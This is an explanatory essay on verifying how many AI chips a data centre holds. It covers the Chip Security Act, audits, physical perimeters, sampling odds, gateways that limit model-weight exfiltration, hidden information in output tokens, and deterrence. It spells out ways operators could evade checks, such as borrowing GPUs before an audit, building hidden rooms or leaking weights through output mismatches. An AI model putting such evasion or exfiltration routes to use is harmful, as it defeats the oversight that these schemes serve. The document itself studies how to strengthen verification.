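No US law yet requires chips to report their location. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by November Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

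The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. Chips that stay in the United States would be exempt, and it seems that chips already abroad would be too, unless they change hands. The act could help detect smuggling, but it would not create a complete registry.

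The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement the requirements. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect.

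One permitted mechanism is a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived. With the same warning, an operator that had sold 256 of its 1,024 GPUs could borrow 256 others for the day, and auditors who only counted them would find nothing missing. To catch this, they would have to match each GPU's identity with the registry, and preferably have it answer a challenge while they watched.

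## What a perimeter and its sensors must guarantee at an AI data centre

An audit shows how many GPUs were in a building on the day the auditors came. To certify a number for the months between audits, a verifier also has to control what enters, which requires a *perimeter*, a closed boundary that nothing relevant can cross unobserved. A hardware perimeter limits how many chips are inside, and a data perimeter limits what they can send out.

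Suppose a verifier wants to certify that one data centre holds at most 1,024 GPUs throughout a year. It searches the site in January and keeps a running total from then on:

N ≤ B + A − R

The site holds at most B + A − R GPUs, where B is the number found in the baseline inspection, A is the number that have arrived since, and R is the number the verifier has seen leave. If inspectors find 1,024 GPUs in January, and the verifier then sees 64 replacements arrive and 64 broken ones leave, the bound is still 1,024. The verifier should subtract only the departures it has checked, because subtracting a GPU that never left could make the bound false, while missing a real departure only makes it higher than necessary.

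The certificate rests on six physical assumptions:

1. The boundary is closed.
2. The baseline inspection covered everything inside it.
3. Someone checks every later delivery.
4. Declared equipment contains only what it should.
5. Each attested key belongs to a known physical chip.
6. The sensors are authentic, view the right scene and have no gaps.

### The boundary and the first search

If the site has a loading door that nobody watches, GPUs can arrive without being added to A. The verifier would still certify 1,024, however many came in. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter and of everyone who enters or leaves, including which devices they handle while inside. In a shared building, the walls, floors and ceilings next to other tenants are also part of the boundary.

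A gap in the baseline inspection makes B too low, and even perfect monitoring afterwards won't correct the error. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing *design information verification* from nuclear inspectors, who check a facility's plans and visit it during construction to make sure that nobody builds hidden rooms or piping.

Inspectors could compare an existing building's outside measurements with the space they can account for. Suppose a floor measures 100 metres by 50, or 5,000 square metres, but the rooms, corridors and walls add up to 4,975. The missing 25 square metres could fit eight racks holding 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total, with space to walk between the racks.

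### Deliveries, equipment and keys

Inspectors need to check every delivery, because one lorry can carry 32 servers containing 256 GPUs. If they opened one delivery in ten at random, they would miss that lorry nine times out of ten and certify a total that was 256 too low. They also need to check spare parts, furniture and anything else large enough to contain a GPU.

The fourth assumption is that the cases contain what inspectors think they contain. An inspector who counts 128 servers and multiplies by eight gets 1,024 GPUs, which is correct only if every server contains eight and the site's storage and network cabinets contain none. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares ways of checking hardware. Inspectors could check most of a site by eye or with measuring devices. Opening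 a server takes it out of service but can reveal undeclared parts. Inspectors can also X-ray a component and compare it with one known to be genuine, and a laboratory can take a component apart completely, though this may destroy it.

Counting chips is easier than establishing that they can be trusted. *A system overview* treats any processor that a party did not make domestically as untrusted, even after an inspection. This matters for a device that reports measurements, but an inspector counting the GPUs in a server only needs to recognise them.

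If the first four assumptions hold, there are at most 1,024 GPUs in the hall, whichever keys they contain. But without a link between keys and chips, a relay to declared GPUs in another building could still make a false claim about the operator's total look true. An inspector therefore has to record which key belongs to which chip while the hall is isolated.

### Sensors

A sensor can fail the verifier even if every reading carries a valid signature. The nuclear record shows that an authentic camera may be pointed at the wrong thing, so inspectors have to choose each camera's position, confirm that the cameras together cover every entrance, and return to check that nobody has moved them. Baker and colleagues would use tamper-evident cameras, and note that security cameras are already standard in data centres.

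*A system overview* proposes that some of the verifier's sensors send only an alarm, to protect the operator's secrets. Such a sensor is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it is broken. It would need to send a regular signed message, like the heartbeats in collective attestation, so that the verifier could tell the difference.

Even reliable cameras leave gaps. Suppose 40 cameras each cover a different part of the boundary and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one is down for about 340 hours a year. With two cameras on every part, some part of the boundary would be unwatched for only about 20 minutes a year, but a shared power supply could remove most of that benefit. After any gap long enough to bring hardware in, the verifier can vouch only for the period before the gap until inspectors search the site again.

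Electricity and cooling meters are also sensors, but a power meter alone is weak evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs that a trusted meter might fail to exclude hidden work of up to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity. The strictest additional checks reduced that limit to 0.059 times.

### What a random sample can find

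Inspectors cannot open every server on every visit, so most designs rely on random samples. If a fraction p of the units has a flaw, and a check always finds a flaw that is there, then n random checks find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks and a flaw rate of 1%, the probability of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This probability hardly depends on the number of servers, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 as for 10,000. If each check finds only half the flaws it should, the probability falls to 78%.

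Rare flaws are much harder to find. If one unit in 10,000 is flawed, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors would have to open 9,500 of 10,000 servers to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one.

How much a missed server matters depends on how much computing its undeclared chips can do. Suppose ten of 10,000 servers each contain eight undeclared GPUs. Those 80 GPUs, each running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, would need about a year to reach the "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations. Checking 300 randomly chosen servers once has only a 26% chance of finding any of the ten, but checking a fresh random sample of 300 every month has a 97% chance of finding at least one within the year. A hundred such servers would reach the threshold in 36 days, but a single round of 300 checks would probably find at least one of them.

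Destructive tests provide much less assurance because inspectors can afford so few. MIRI puts the price of a rack at about $4 million, so taking apart ten could cost $40 million. If 1% of the racks had hidden modifications, a sample of ten would include a modified rack about 10% of the time. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding one only if the operator had modified about a quarter of its racks.

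All these calculations assume that the flawed units are on the list from which the inspectors draw their sample. If the operator supplies that list, a rack in an undeclared room won't be on it, so inspectors can't select that rack whether they check 300 racks or every rack on the list.

Under the inspection plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors visit declared data centres to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. This can reveal that declared chips have gone missing, which is the plan's main purpose, but it cannot reveal undeclared chips.

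To find an undeclared room, inspectors have to sample the building itself. Suppose a data centre has two floors of 5,000 square metres each, which inspectors divide into 10,000 one-metre squares. A hidden room of 25 square metres occupies 0.25% of the squares. Inspectors who examine 300 random squares have a 53% chance of checking at least one in the hidden room, and examining 1,200 raises that chance to about 95%. They must draw the grid from their own measurements, because the operator's floor plan might leave the room out. They also need to look behind walls, above ceilings and under raised floors.

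For the baseline inspection, inspectors may as well examine every square. At two minutes each, 10,000 squares would take ten inspectors a little over four working days. Sampling would then be useful for unannounced return visits.

### A perimeter for data

Some designers accept that an operator might run undeclared work inside a data centre, and try to stop it from bringing out the results. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway at the boundary of the site that keeps a record of all its traffic:

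1. Every cable that carries data in or out passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could otherwise fill freely, such as certain numbers in its header. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. The operator keeps the contents.
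5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work accounts for it without showing it to the verifier.

A random sample of 3,200 hashes would detect false reporting in 0.1% of the records with 96% probability.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. For the overwriting in step 2, each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither controls the result. An optical splitter, little more than fused glass fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

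The gateway does not count chips, and Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope" of their work. A hidden cluster inside the site could train a model without sending anything through the gateway. But if the operator sent the model out through the gateway, a random check might find data that no declared work could explain. The certificate would then cover information, for example by limiting how many unexplained bits can leave the site each second.

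### Why a few kilobits a second may be acceptable

Preventing every possible leak would be extremely expensive, so MIRI's study accepts a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take

(70 × 10^9 × 8) / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds

to leave, or about 3.5 years. By then the model would probably be obsolete.

The certificate has to state which boundary the limit applies to. MIRI's example encloses each group of eight racks, or 576 GPUs, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 174 groups. If each group could leak 5 kilobits a second off-site, together they could send out the same model in about a week. The site as a whole therefore needs its own limit.

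Model outputs are the largest remaining problem. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and small differences in rounding can lead to slightly different tokens when the verifier re-runs the model. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, which could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for this even with checks, based on results in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

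They calculate that a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, 1,024 GPUs could leak about 205 kilobits a second, 41 times MIRI's figure of 5 kilobits a second. That would be enough to copy out the 70-billion-parameter model in about a month.

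*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a way to limit this leftover information. All traffic passes through the verifier's device, which records cryptographic commitments to that traffic. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well. Either party could redo the computation in an enclosure that the other controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

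Information theory gives a measure of how well is well enough. If a permitted computation assigns probability q to the token that actually appeared, that token carries at most

−log2(q)

bits that the computation does not explain, on average over many tokens. At q = 0.5 this is one bit, and at q = 0.99 it is about 0.0145 bits. For 1,024 GPUs producing about 2 million tokens a second, 99% predictability still leaves 30 kilobits a second. To get down to 5, it would have to be about 99.8%.

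Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that gives identical output every time under fixed conditions, including code that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026. If the operator also records details such as how many requests the GPUs processed together, a re-run could match the original bit for bit, and the outputs would contain almost no information that the re-run couldn't account for.

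### Results that never have to leave

Even a perfectly enforced limit of 5 kilobits a second on outgoing data restricts much less than a limit on chips. It lets out about 20 gigabytes a year, enough for roughly three billion words of plain text. A hidden model could stay inside and still send out its most valuable answers, since a 1,000-word answer takes only about ten seconds to transmit.

Some results can be useful without crossing the boundary as data. Staff could read them inside the site and act on them, or the operator could use them to improve a declared model that it is allowed to release. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that very small amounts of outgoing information could still be useful, and say that detecting the hidden computation needs other checks. Their design also does not limit hidden communication into the site and, like any measure at a single site, has no effect on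 chips elsewhere.

A data perimeter is well suited to enforcing a rule against secretly deploying a large model to many outside users, because the traffic would be hard to hide. It provides little evidence that nobody has trained such a model.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, verify a whole agreement by itself. States could use several layers at once, so that one might detect a violation that another missed.

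| Layer | How it would deal with undeclared chips | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips refuse to do work that breaks the rules | Current chips are probably too easy to tamper with |
| Network taps | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction, or servers lock themselves | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whichever of those two methods the network-tap layer does not use | Measurements are imprecise and some of the analysis is unsolved |
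| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden clusters | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions expose hidden clusters | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden clusters | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

In this scheme, network taps and power meters observe only known machines, so they do not find undeclared clusters, and adding more taps would not help. Baker and colleagues therefore add chip tracking or locked servers to complete those two layers. They also argue that, in general, a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator needs only one way to hide a violation.

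The hardware perimeter depends on all six of its assumptions holding. If each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about 74%. Extra layers help if they test the same assumption in different ways, for instance if a camera, a guard and a member of staff could each notice an unrecorded delivery.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are especially useful for finding undeclared rooms because the people who build and maintain a data centre know its layout. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. An inspector could show technicians the declared floor plan and ask whether it matches the building. They can answer without revealing anything about models or customers, and their answer does not depend on any chip.

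Someone is more likely to report a violation if more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If that many people knew of a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, at least one would almost certainly do so. With 30 people, the probability would be 45%, and a government could lower it further by choosing them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff a project needs.

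They rank ordinary inspections, cameras and design information verification below the six layers, as supplements that are too narrow or too easy to evade. One reason is that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre, such as one under water. That is a good argument against relying on inspections to cover a whole country, but a weaker one against using them to certify a single building, where inspectors know where to look and can search everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more heavily on inspections, partly because they are technically possible now.

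### Does detection have to be certain?

A verifier may be able to deter cheating without detecting every case. *A system overview* borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This is an opponent who will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but who does not want anyone to find out. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

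If an operator would lose 20 times as much by being caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. If the loss would be only twice the gain, the chance has to be above 50%. The verifier has an advantage over defenders in ordinary computer security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works, because a covert adversary has to avoid every layer of detection every time.

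The argument depends on the penalty being large compared with the gain. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from secret AI development might accept a high risk of sanctions. It might also stop caring about secrecy once it was close to success. Checking a sample of declared racks does not deter an operator from hiding chips in an undeclared room, because no penalty is a deterrent when there is no chance of detection.

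False alarms weaken deterrence further. Suppose 5 of 100 operators are cheating, and each month a monitoring system has a 5% chance of detecting each cheat and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about each honest operator. About 79% of the alarms would be false. Punishing every alarm would soon destroy the agreement, but a verifier would deter nobody if it accepted every excuse. *A system overview* concludes that the two sides must test the system to learn what normally causes false alarms, and agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

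This seems a reasonable basis for monitoring known hardware, where repeated checks can add up to a high chance of detection. To find undeclared hardware, the verifier first needs a search that has some chance of reaching the chips.

### What the designers have not built or tested

The designers are open about how much work remains:

- Cankaya and colleagues have not built their gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect specialised hardware to close the gap, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.
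- The ICML proposal includes a sketch of a plan for a prototype.
- MIRI bases its defences against leaks on three weeks of research. It estimates that parts would cost 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, not counting guards and inspections, and expects states to want a prototype that experts have tried to defeat.
- *A system overview* leaves open how to install and power network taps securely, and which alarm channel rival states could trust. Its author also knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.
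- Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small computing clusters that both sides can secure. They also want outside experts to attack the finished systems.

Naci Cankaya wrote *A system overview* and the MIRI study and led the work on the gateway, so these three designs give each other less independent support than they might seem to.

The physical perimeter has received the least detailed design work, although the other measures depend on it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and sensors already block any other route out of the site. *A system overview* makes a similar assumption and leaves the secure setup of the site for later. Searches, guards and cameras need no new technology, but someone still has to write the procedure for a baseline inspection of an AI data centre and test it in a building where another team has hidden some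 GPUs.
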